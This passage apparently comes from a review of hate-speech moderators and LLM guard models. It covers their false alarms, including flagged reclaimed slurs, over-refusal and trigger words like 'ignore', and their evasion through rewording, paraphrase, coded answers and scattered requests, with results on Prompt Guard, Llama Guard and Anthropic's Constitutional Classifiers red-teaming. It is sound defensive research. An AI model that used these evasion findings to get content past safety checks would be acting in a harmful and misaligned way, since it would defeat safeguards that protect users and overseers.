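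*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial moderation services still often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate, and flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. The study tested five services with about five million queries in 2024, including Perspective and the service that OpenAI used as ChatGPT's hate-speech filter. In the most extreme case, Google's general text-moderation service, a different product from Perspective, flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

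HateCheck's successors provide more evidence on counter-speech than on reclaimed slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked the translated sentences, and the researchers kept 13,579 cases on which all three annotators agreed. The language models they tested still had trouble with counter-speech and with hate that avoids open insults, and they did worst on slang. The researchers mostly left out misspellings to simplify translation, so this newest version barely tests whether language models have become better at reading disguised words.

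The best recent evidence on reclaimed slurs is *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of language-model guards. It used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. In about 59 percent of the posts, a majority of labellers judged the use to be reclaimed. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged all of those posts and nearly all the hateful ones, though its developers designed it for requests to language models rather than social-media posts. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs at high rates.

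All the systems agreed poorly with the community's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below 0. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o weren't consistently better than the specialised guards. Perspective ranked near the bottom, so the newer systems have improved on it somewhat, but this function remains close to unsolved.

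### Harmless requests with alarming words

Guards have done better with ordinary words that only sound dangerous. XSTest, a public benchmark, contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, including questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. Like HateCheck, it tests whether a system responds to the meaning of the whole sentence or only to a single word.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces Arbiter, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Arbiter flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless requests and had an F1 of 95.57 percent. A later guard, LR-Guard, does similar reasoning without writing it out. It flagged 4.0 percent of them and had an F1 of 95.26 percent, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026).

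Both papers emphasise false alarms, but their figures also imply how many harmful requests the guards missed. Arbiter's false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent is 12 of the 250 harmless requests, and its F1 score then implies that it missed 6 of the 200 harmful ones. LR-Guard made 10 false alarms and missed 9 harmful requests. These differences are far too small to rank the guards, and both results come from the guards' own developers. Even so, a guard that wrongly flags about one in 20 sentences chosen to provoke false alarms is clearly doing more than matching words.

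Small guards that look for attempts to override a language model's instructions have had more trouble with false alarms. Such attempts often contain the word "ignore", but so do many innocent sentences. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that Meta's first Prompt Guard and a detector from ProtectAI both flagged a harmless sentence containing the word. It calls this over-defense and introduces NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three such trigger words.

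*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject to test guards that mainly look for harmful content. As the number of trigger words rose from one to three, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.8 to 10.6 percent for Granite, from 0 to 3.5 percent for Qwen3Guard, and from 0.9 to 2.7 percent for WildGuard. The error counts are small, at most 12 in a group of 113 prompts. ShieldGemma made no false alarms, but this is less impressive because its policies concern things like hate speech, for which a trigger word such as "ignore" has no special meaning.

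WildGuard's false alarms depend heavily on the particular word in the text. It flagged at most 3 percent of the harmless prompts in any NotInject group, but 100 percent of the posts with reclaimed slurs. An operator who tested it only on NotInject would conclude that it rarely raises false alarms.

### What fewer missed detections cost

Guards that take a written policy are easy to adjust, so one way to try to reduce false alarms is to rewrite the policy. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in their study, though a program that called every post reclaimed would have had an F1 of about 0.74. ShieldGemma's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for hateful ones. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma had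 become more lenient without getting better at telling reclaimed uses from hateful ones.

Changing a guard's prompt, without changing the model, can also reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared a short prompt with a more detailed one for Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model used as a guard. The detailed prompt raised F1 on all five collections of attacks, in one case from 0.78 to 0.93, but lowered it on all five collections meant to test whether a guard lets ordinary users through. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.88. If every prompt in that set is harmless, these scores imply that the share wrongly flagged rose from about 9 to 21 percent.

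Newer systems don't always have to trade missed abuse against false alarms. The table shows the share of harmless texts flagged, the share of hateful texts missed, and the AUC-ROC that Hartmann and colleagues found for Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service in 2024.

| Test texts | Perspective: false alarms / missed / AUC-ROC | OpenAI: false alarms / missed / AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (subtle hate, machine-written) | 1% / 75% / 0.83 | 6% / about 54% / 0.87 |
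| SBIC (subtle hate, real posts) | 22% / 55% / 0.74 | 9% / 53% / 0.81 |
| HateXplain (short, open hate) | 42% / 21% / 0.70 | 41% / 9% / 0.87 |
| Civil Comments (longer comments) | 3% / 21% / 0.97 | 17% / 26% / 0.87 |

The 54 percent miss rate is a correction of the 33.2 percent printed in the paper. The printed figure can't be right, because half the test set was hateful and the service had a 5.6 percent false alarm rate and 70.3 percent overall accuracy.

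On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service missed less hate than Perspective but made more false alarms. It did better on both counts on SBIC and HateXplain, and worse on both on Civil Comments. A lower threshold would have helped Perspective on ToxiGen, where it missed three-quarters of the hate and flagged almost nothing harmless. But a site can't choose a separate threshold for each kind of comment in advance, and on HateXplain Perspective was already flagging 42 percent of the harmless posts.

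## Rewording: tests of moderation services and guard models

Rewording an insult gets around all the repairs for disguised spelling, because it leaves only ordinary words in their normal form. For example, "Are you really that ignorant?" can become "Are you truly that uninformed?" Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found that four commercial moderation services all flagged the first question and passed the second. A spell-checker finds nothing to correct in the reworded question, and a byte-level model has no disguised word to recover. A filter can try to turn "st.upid" back into "stupid", but a reworded sentence has no single original to restore, so the classifier has to recognise the insult from its meaning.

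Rewording used to take more effort than misspelling because someone had to think of each new sentence, but a language model can now do it in bulk. Rewording is also harder to test fairly because it can soften or remove an insult, which swapping two letters doesn't do, so a classifier may be right to pass the reworded text. A useful test therefore has to check how many of the reworded texts are still abusive.

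### Four services and two ways to reword

Achara and Chhabra tested four moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google Cloud's text-moderation service (which uses the PaLM 2 language model) and a BERT-based service from Clarifai. They used comments from a Jigsaw collection that mention gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, plus 1,147 political comments from Reddit. For OpenAI, they used the service's own yes-or-no classification. For the other three, they counted a comment as unsafe if any score reached 0.5, although Jigsaw recommends a threshold of at least 0.7 for Perspective.

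They reworded the comments in two ways. The first was back-translation, in which a program translated one randomly chosen sentence per comment into German and back again. The second was to ask OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite the whole comment, without telling it to keep the meaning or tone.

Back-translation left most verdicts unchanged. On the Reddit comments, however, rewording by GPT-3.5 changed most of the unsafe verdicts from OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai to safe. OpenAI's service flagged only 35 percent of the comments it had flagged before. Google's service also changed many verdicts, but it switched from safe to unsafe at a similar rate as from unsafe to safe.

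The gap between the two methods is less informative than it looks because back-translation altered only one sentence, leaving most of a longer comment unchanged, while GPT-3.5 could change everything. Translation software is also designed to preserve meaning, including insults. GPT-3.5 was not being used that way, and its training as a polite assistant probably made it tone the comments down.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of comments each service flagged. The first figure is for back-translation and the second is for GPT-3.5.

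| Comments | OpenAI | Perspective | Google Cloud | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.9 / 20.1 | 1.3 / 7.3 | 3.9 / 12.4 | 1.7 / 6.0 |
| Ethnicity | 5.7 / 28.3 | 1.8 / 10.2 | 4.8 / 16.2 | 1.7 / 5.4 |
| Disability | 4.7 / 21.4 | 1.7 / 11.0 | 2.8 / 8.8 | 2.3 / 10.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 5.7 / 31.8 | 2.6 / 14.4 | 3.7 / 14.6 | 2.9 / 8.9 |
| Reddit (politics) | 5.7 / 20.1 | 1.8 / 14.0 | 6.4 / 17.4 | 2.3 / 12.8 |

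### A measure that can read zero

It would be easy to mistake these figures for evasion rates. Achara and Chhabra count an unsafe verdict as 1 and a safe one as 0, and take the absolute difference between the mean verdict before and after rewording:

E = |mean before − mean after|

Suppose a service flags 50 of 100 comments. After rewording, 20 of those 50 pass, but the service flags 20 that it had passed before. It still flags 50 comments, so E is 0, even though 40 verdicts have changed. In general, if a share a of all comments flips to safe and a share b flips to unsafe, E is |a − b|, while the share of changed verdicts is a + b. E is therefore only a lower limit on the share of changed verdicts, so OpenAI's 31.8 means that at least 31.8 percent of the verdicts on those comments changed. Google's figures probably understate the changes most, since its verdicts changed in both directions.

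E also depends on how many comments a service flagged before rewording. If it flagged 10 percent of them, E could be no more than 10 points, even if every flagged comment got through after rewording. Achara and Chhabra describe Clarifai's service as having the lowest error, yet most of the Reddit comments it had flagged got past it after rewriting. A drop of 12.8 points is consistent with this only if the service had flagged about a quarter of the comments or fewer, assuming that few verdicts changed the other way. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's service had flagged about 31 percent. The shares of flagged Reddit comments that got past the two services may therefore be much closer than their E values of 20.1 and 12.8.

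### How much of the change is error

Achara and Chhabra read 300 harmful comments that GPT-3.5 had reworded, to check whether they were still abusive. They found that 19 of the 200 from the Jigsaw sets and 16 of the 100 from the Reddit set had become harmless, so a service would be right to pass those comments.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many harmful comments the service missed after rewriting. Of every 100 Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had flagged, 65 passed once rewritten. If 16 of the 100 had become harmless, at least 49 of the 65 were still harmful. This assumes that the hand-checked comments resembled the ones the service had flagged.

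The correction is probably too small, though, because it counts each comment as either harmful or harmless. "You are a bad man" became "You are not a good person", and "looks like a slob" became "looks unkempt". These are still unkind, but fewer readers would call them toxic. Perspective's score estimates the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, so it should fall, and a score below 0.5 could be correct. GPT-3.5 also turned "a NASTY WOMAN" into "one fierce woman", which sounds like praise. A better test would have had people rate the toxicity of both versions, as Kurita and colleagues did for misspelled comments.

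### Six guard models and their paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran a similar test on guards that judge a language model's answers. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. In this study, a score of 1 means safe and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe, the reverse of Perspective's scale.

A guard could rate even a polite refusal as unsafe. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The researchers also wrote refusals and agreements by hand and scored them as answers to many prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.976. But after at least one prompt, its score for that sentence differed by 0.988 from its score for a standard refusal, so the sentence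 must have scored close to 0.

For the main test, Qwen 1.5, a 4-billion-parameter language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, paraphrased each answer several times and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as flipped if the guard gave at least one paraphrase the opposite verdict. Depending on the guard, 59 to 80 percent of the answers first classified as unsafe flipped, compared with only 0.5 to 4.3 percent of those first classified as safe.

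The first range is alarming, but it overstates how often a single rewording works, because one flipped paraphrase is enough for the whole answer to count as flipped. It is a fair measure of the risk from someone who can keep trying.

Most of the answers also seem to have been safe. Among those that the larger Granite Guardian rated 0.75 or higher, 0.06 percent flipped, so there must have been at least about 1,500 answers in that group. When unsafe verdicts are rare, many of them may be false alarms, and a paraphrase that changes a false alarm to a safe verdict corrects a mistake. The answers had no human labels, so the flip rate measures consistency, not accuracy.

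Some paraphrases had also changed the meaning. The larger Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and its supposed equivalent, "Prevent any unauthorized access", at 0.90. If the first sentence is about immigrants, the second is much milder.

Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen as a judge of paraphrases on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, only 64 percent were close in meaning by the human ratings. That figure is too low for judging generated paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were close in meaning. By the published counts, the judge accepted 57 percent of the close pairs and 10 percent of the others. If 80 percent of the generated paraphrases were good, about 96 percent of those it accepted would be good. A set of ten accepted paraphrases would still contain at least one bad one about 36 percent of the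 time, and one is enough to flip an answer. Accepting only confident judgments would make the filter stricter but would discard most of the good paraphrases.

### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. They took the target from the guard's own scores, so this self-supervised method, unlike training on generated attacks, doesn't need a correct label for each example.

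1. **Scores.** The guard scores every paraphrase in a set. Suppose the safety scores are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.90.
2. **Log-odds.** The program converts each score p into z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. The example gives −2.20, −1.99, −1.73, −0.41 and 2.20.
3. **Skew.** It checks whether the values trail off to one side by comparing the quartiles: (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁). Here the quartiles are −1.99, −1.73 and −0.41, and the result is about 0.7, so the long tail is on the safe side.
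4. **Target.** If the tail is on the safe side, the target is the score a quarter of the way up the list, here 0.12. If it is on the unsafe side, the target is the score three-quarters of the way up. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the middle, at the 40th percentile.
5. **Training.** The program adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target, which is 0.22 in the example.

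In this example, the paraphrase that scored 0.90 would have passed, and training pulls its score down towards 0.12, which is what a developer would want if the answer is harmful. But if the scores were 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the target would be 0.88, and training would pull the lowest score up. If the answer was harmful and the guard had scored only one of the five versions correctly, it would learn to get that one wrong as well. The method uses no human labels that could prevent this, so it relies on the guard being right about most paraphrases in a set.

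The researchers also tried using the plain mean of the scores as the target. This often produced the fewest flips, but it pushed scores upward and made the guards less accurate. A low flip rate is of little use unless the guard is also accurate, because a guard that called everything safe would never flip.

### What the training gained and cost

The table shows results before and after training with the skew-based target. The flip rates are for answers the guard first classified as unsafe or safe, and accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a public set of answers with human safety labels.

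| Guard (parameters) | Unsafe answers flipped | Safe answers flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion) | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8 billion) | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
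| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

The flip rate among unsafe answers fell for every guard, and the average fell by about a third, from 68 to 45 percent. Pinneri and Louizos give a larger headline reduction of about 58 percent. They sorted the answers into three groups by original score (up to 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.75 or higher) and averaged the three flip rates. This average can fall without any verdict changing, as the paper's experiment with temperature scaling shows. Temperature scaling divides each log-odds value by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves the answer into the middle group but leaves it unsafe. For the larger ShieldGemma, temperature scaling cut the three-group average from 29.8 to 1.1 percent but left the flip rates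 at the 0.5 threshold unchanged.

The main drawback is that safe answers flipped more often after training in five of the six guards. Even small increases matter because there were probably far more safe answers than unsafe ones. In a hypothetical set of 50 unsafe and 1,950 safe answers, about 65 would flip before training and about 74 after it, at the average rates and if the groups stayed the same size. An operator might still accept this if missed detections are worse than false alarms.

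Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was about 1.6 points. This is good evidence that training did more than push every score in one direction. However, ShieldGemma was still wrong on more than half of the BeaverTails answers, so its greater consistency is of little use there.

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar wording, using paraphrases in the style of Shakespeare, pirates, legal documents and melodrama. Among answers that a guard had confidently called unsafe, flips fell for all six guards. Among answers confidently called safe, flips rose for three guards, including the larger Granite Guardian, whose rate went from 19 to 27 percent. These styles are unusual, but style alone seems a poor reason for a guard to call a harmless answer unsafe.

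Model size didn't reliably predict consistency. Before training, the larger Llama Guard was more consistent than the smaller one on both safe and unsafe answers. The larger Granite Guardian flipped less on safe answers but more on unsafe ones, and the larger ShieldGemma did the opposite. After training, the smaller guard in each pair flipped less on unsafe answers. The smaller guards were less consistent, however, on the researchers' handwritten refusals and agreements. None of the six guards has more than 9 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how consistent much larger models would be.

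### Newer tests

The services and models in these two studies may have changed or been replaced since 2025. OpenAI has retired the text-moderation model that Achara and Chhabra used, and Jigsaw is closing Perspective. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's replacement, omni-moderation, while repeating an earlier study of hate speech written by language models. The tests used programs that misspell words, swap them for near-synonyms or paraphrase whole texts, and most of these programs could query the detector over 100 times per text.

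Swapping words was generally the most effective method. Most evasion rates were lower against omni-moderation than against the old model, and the rates differed by about 5 points on average. Even the least effective program, which altered individual characters, got 71 percent of the texts past omni-moderation, or 67 percent on a newly drawn sample. Some of the small improvement may not be real, because six of the 120 texts in the comparison were below the old model's threshold before they were changed, which would have inflated the evasion rate against that model.

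On the other hand, the average may understate the improvement on texts that were still hateful. A word-swapping program can succeed by replacing the name of the group under attack, and a detector may then be right to pass the text. When Becker and colleagues used a version that almost never changed such names, its success rate was 13 points lower against omni-moderation than against the old model. The problem was worse with paraphrasing. Becker and colleagues read ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective and found that four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. Ten texts are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that raw evasion rates for paraphrases can be far too high. The study used the September 2024 version of omni-moderation, so even this test doesn't cover the latest systems.

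In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 newer guards, including some that run on leading commercial models. These guards check each action before an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools) takes it. The researchers reworded the user's request in English and left the action unchanged, so a correct verdict should have stayed the same. A language model wrote four of the six altered versions, a person wrote one, and one only added typing errors.

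The study also included a placebo that changed only the spaces. One guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7 percent of its verdicts on the placebo. Without that comparison, ordinary instability would have looked like an effect of rewording. After each guard's placebo rate was subtracted, rewording changed at most 1.4 percent of the verdicts of any general-purpose model. For four guards built specially for agents, the rates were 1.3 to 3.5 percent.

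One of those four, ShieldAgent, is a real example of changes cancelling out. When a person reworded the requests, 7.1 percent of its verdicts changed, but its false-alarm rate fell by only 1.0 point and its detection rate rose by only 1.1. The share of actions it blocked therefore changed by about 0.4 points, and Achara and Chhabra's measure would have shown only that change.

These results are encouraging for recent guards, but they don't show that the guards would recognise reworded abuse, because the researchers reworded the user's request and left the harmful content unchanged. The most accurate guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when they removed the request altogether, so rewording it could hardly have affected those verdicts.

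A guard's size mattered more when the researchers translated the requests into other languages. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses in detection. The largest loss was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B on requests in Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions instead, while results for the leading commercial models barely changed.

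## Guards built for language models: successive versions and training on generated attacks

When chatbots became popular, existing comment classifiers were the obvious way to screen them. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this worked. Its dataset contains 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. About 7 percent were toxic, including some jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

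### Comment classifiers on chatbot prompts

The table gives results on the half of the prompts that Lin and colleagues kept for testing. The three RoBERTa models differ only in their training data.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (threshold 0.7) | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
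| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat prompts | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective's figures imply that it caught about 10 toxic prompts, missed 360 and raised 1 false alarm. It caught only one jailbreak. People on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask for things, and a request for abusive text can be polite. Model size doesn't explain the misses, because RoBERTa did far better after training on the right kind of text.

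Perspective's scores were more informative than a recall of 2.7 percent suggests. To save labelling work, Lin and colleagues treated prompts that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading them. This removed about 60 percent of the prompts and, in a trial, missed only one of 48 toxic ones. Nearly all the toxic prompts must therefore have scored above 0.04, but hardly any scored above 0.7. But a chatbot operator couldn't simply lower the threshold to 0.04, because Perspective would then flag about 40 percent of all prompts.

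### The first Llama Guard

Two months later, Meta published *Llama Guard*, which describes a guard designed for chatbots. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that comment classifiers enforce a fixed policy and don't distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer. They trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 10,500 prompts and answers that Meta's own testers had labelled. Jigsaw had used 38 million labelled comments for its byte-level model. Llama Guard needed far fewer examples because Llama 2 had already learned a great deal from general text.

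Inan and colleagues compared the systems by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set, whereas it always gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

| Test texts | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
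| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's lead on Meta's texts is large partly because Meta labelled them by the same rules it used to train Llama Guard, and because about 58 percent of the harmful prompts concerned planning crimes, for which Perspective has no category. But Llama Guard also led on violence and hate, the category closest to Perspective's purpose, by 0.857 to 0.578. On the two outside test sets, its lead over Perspective shrank to between 0.06 and 0.10. OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard on OpenAI's own test set, but Llama Guard moved ahead, with a score of 0.872, when the researchers added a few examples per category to its prompt.

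Perspective ranked ToxicChat's chatbot prompts fairly well. Its score of 0.532 there was its lowest, but guessing would score only about 0.07, compared with 0.48 on Meta's prompts. This again suggests that much of the trouble came from the threshold.

These comparisons don't measure evasion, because nobody disguised the test texts to get them past a guard. Inan and colleagues warn of a weakness that older toxicity classifiers didn't have. Llama Guard is a language model that follows instructions, so the text it checks may contain instructions that change how it classifies that text.

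### Two versions of Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard has a narrower purpose than Llama Guard. It looks for text meant to override a language model's instructions, whether a user types it or someone hides it in a web page the model processes. A plainly harmful question without such text should pass. The table compares the two versions, using the fact sheets Meta published with them, *Prompt Guard 86M* and *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*.

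| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 86 million | 86 or 22 million |
| Tokenization | No special measures stated | Modified to resist added spaces and broken-up tokens |
| Input length | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Advice for longer texts | Split them and scan every part | The same |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate (English) | 21.2% | 97.5% (larger) or 88.7% (smaller) |

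The 86 million figure excludes the word-piece embedding table, which adds 192 million parameters in version 1 and brings the total to about that of the larger byte-level Perspective model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends the smaller Prompt Guard 2 for developers with little computing power who only need English. The smaller model takes about a fifth as long per text as the larger one but does noticeably worse in other languages.

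The rise from 21.2 to 97.5 percent in attacks caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate can't be due to size, since both models have 86 million parameters outside the embedding table. Meta credits a penalty added to the training objective, which discourages the model from fitting its harmless training prompts too closely. AUC-ROC improved much less, from 0.987 to 0.998. The two measures can differ this much because, if one or two harmless prompts in a hundred score higher than most attacks, AUC-ROC falls only slightly, but a threshold that allows only 1 percent false alarms will miss most of the attacks.

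The main problem with version 1 of Prompt Guard therefore seems to have been false alarms, which fits the finding in *InjecGuard* that it flagged a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore". Meta had reported that version 1 caught 97.5 percent of a different set of unfamiliar jailbreaks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent. All these figures are Meta's own, and the newer ones come from a private benchmark.

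The change in tokenization addresses a weakness known since 2018, when Gröndahl and colleagues got hateful text past word-based models by splitting words with spaces. Meta doesn't explain how the modified tokenizer works or report its effect separately from the other changes. The tokenizer also can't do much about attacks that reword the text.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that older text alterations still evaded small prompt detectors, though one vendor's second version lowered the average evasion rate under character changes from 77.32 to 20.26 percent. These detectors are small models that judge prompt injection rather than toxicity, so the rates are weak evidence of how a large guard would handle a misspelled insult.

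### Long inputs

Meta's advice to split long texts addresses two older problems. A classifier with a limited input length can miss whatever comes after the limit, as Perspective reportedly did after 501 characters. Harmless padding can also dilute harmful text, but splitting limits this because padding in one part can't affect the score of another.

Splitting also produces more false alarms, as the five-word windows for comments did. A document of 5,120 tokens makes ten parts, so to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole document at 1 percent, an operator would need a rate of about 0.1 percent per part if the errors are independent. Meta doesn't report how many attacks Prompt Guard 2 catches at that setting. A boundary may also cut an instruction in two. Overlapping parts would reduce this risk but require more computation.

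### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed account of a guard trained on generated attacks is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The researchers wanted to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in such a field. Their method has five steps.

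1. **Rules.** Developers write a list of what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. **Examples.** A language model without safety training writes requests that cover both parts of the list, together with harmful and harmless answers.
3. **Augmentation.** Programs translate, paraphrase or disguise these examples, sometimes in several ways at once, while trying to preserve their meaning.
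4. **Generated attacks.** A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.
5. **Training.** Two other language models learn from all this text and from a pool of ordinary harmless text. One becomes the input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, and the other becomes the output classifier, which checks Claude's answer.

The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold. During training, the researchers gradually switched from comparing each token's score with the label of the full answer to comparing the highest score so far with that label. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the highest so far is 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so harmless text at the end doesn't lower the value used in training. Gröndahl and colleagues had complained in 2018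 that classifiers respond to how much of a text is toxic rather than whether any of it is, and taking the maximum is one way to address this.

### Adversarial training at a larger scale

The third step is the adversarial training that Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2017, though they thought it impractical to cover every variant of every word. Anthropic instead trains its classifier on a sample of disguises. A language model writes the examples, and programs alter them in bulk. The classifier is itself a language model that can already handle some misspelling, translation and paraphrase, so it can learn to recognise some disguises that weren't in the sample.

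The 2018 test of adversarial training couldn't show general learning, because the same program produced the training examples and the attacks. Sharma and colleagues built a separate set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, using disguises and methods left out of the augmentation. In their automated test on held-out attempts, 86 percent of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded with them. This is much better evidence of general learning than the 2018 recoveries, but the researchers fixed the attacks in advance, so the test didn't include an adaptive attacker.

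They also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Because they varied only size in this comparison, it is direct evidence that larger guards learn more from the same examples. Among the input classifiers, larger ones also lost less performance on unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped too, and more kinds of alteration generally did as well.

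The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation needed for Claude.

### What people found when paid to break it

Human testers attacked an earlier prototype by Sharma and colleagues, not the system that the figures above describe. The prototype was far stricter and refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic. The researchers invited 405 people to try to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours.

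The task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions by a single method. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six. The prototype was hard to break, but that is to be expected of a guard that refuses nearly half of all traffic. Sharma and colleagues report only automated tests of the more usable version.

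To compare defences, the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. About 14 percent succeeded against Claude with only its usual safety training, 2 percent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. An unrestricted model gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16 percent of these prompts, probably because the testers had heavily changed many of the questions while trying to evade the classifiers.

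The most successful reports mainly used harmless-looking rewording, or very long answers that happened to include some material that earned credit from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. They may be right about the long answers. Rewording is harder to judge, as it was in the tests of moderation services. The classifier should let a reworded question through if it now asks for something harmless, but the output classifier should have stopped any answer that was still dangerous.

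The testers also found a software error that let a little more text through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so a guard can fail even when it classifies the text correctly.

### Checking the answer together with the question

A year later, Anthropic published a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the earlier design, which had separate classifiers for input and output. In both cases, the guard missed a meaning that the language model could still recover. Some attackers scattered the parts of a harmful request through a longer text, where the input classifier didn't recognise them. Others got Claude to answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the question.

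However, such disguises can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3 percent under one disguise and 49 percent under the other. An attacker who gets past the guard this way may therefore receive a much worse answer, although the difference between the two disguises suggests that less damaging ones are possible.

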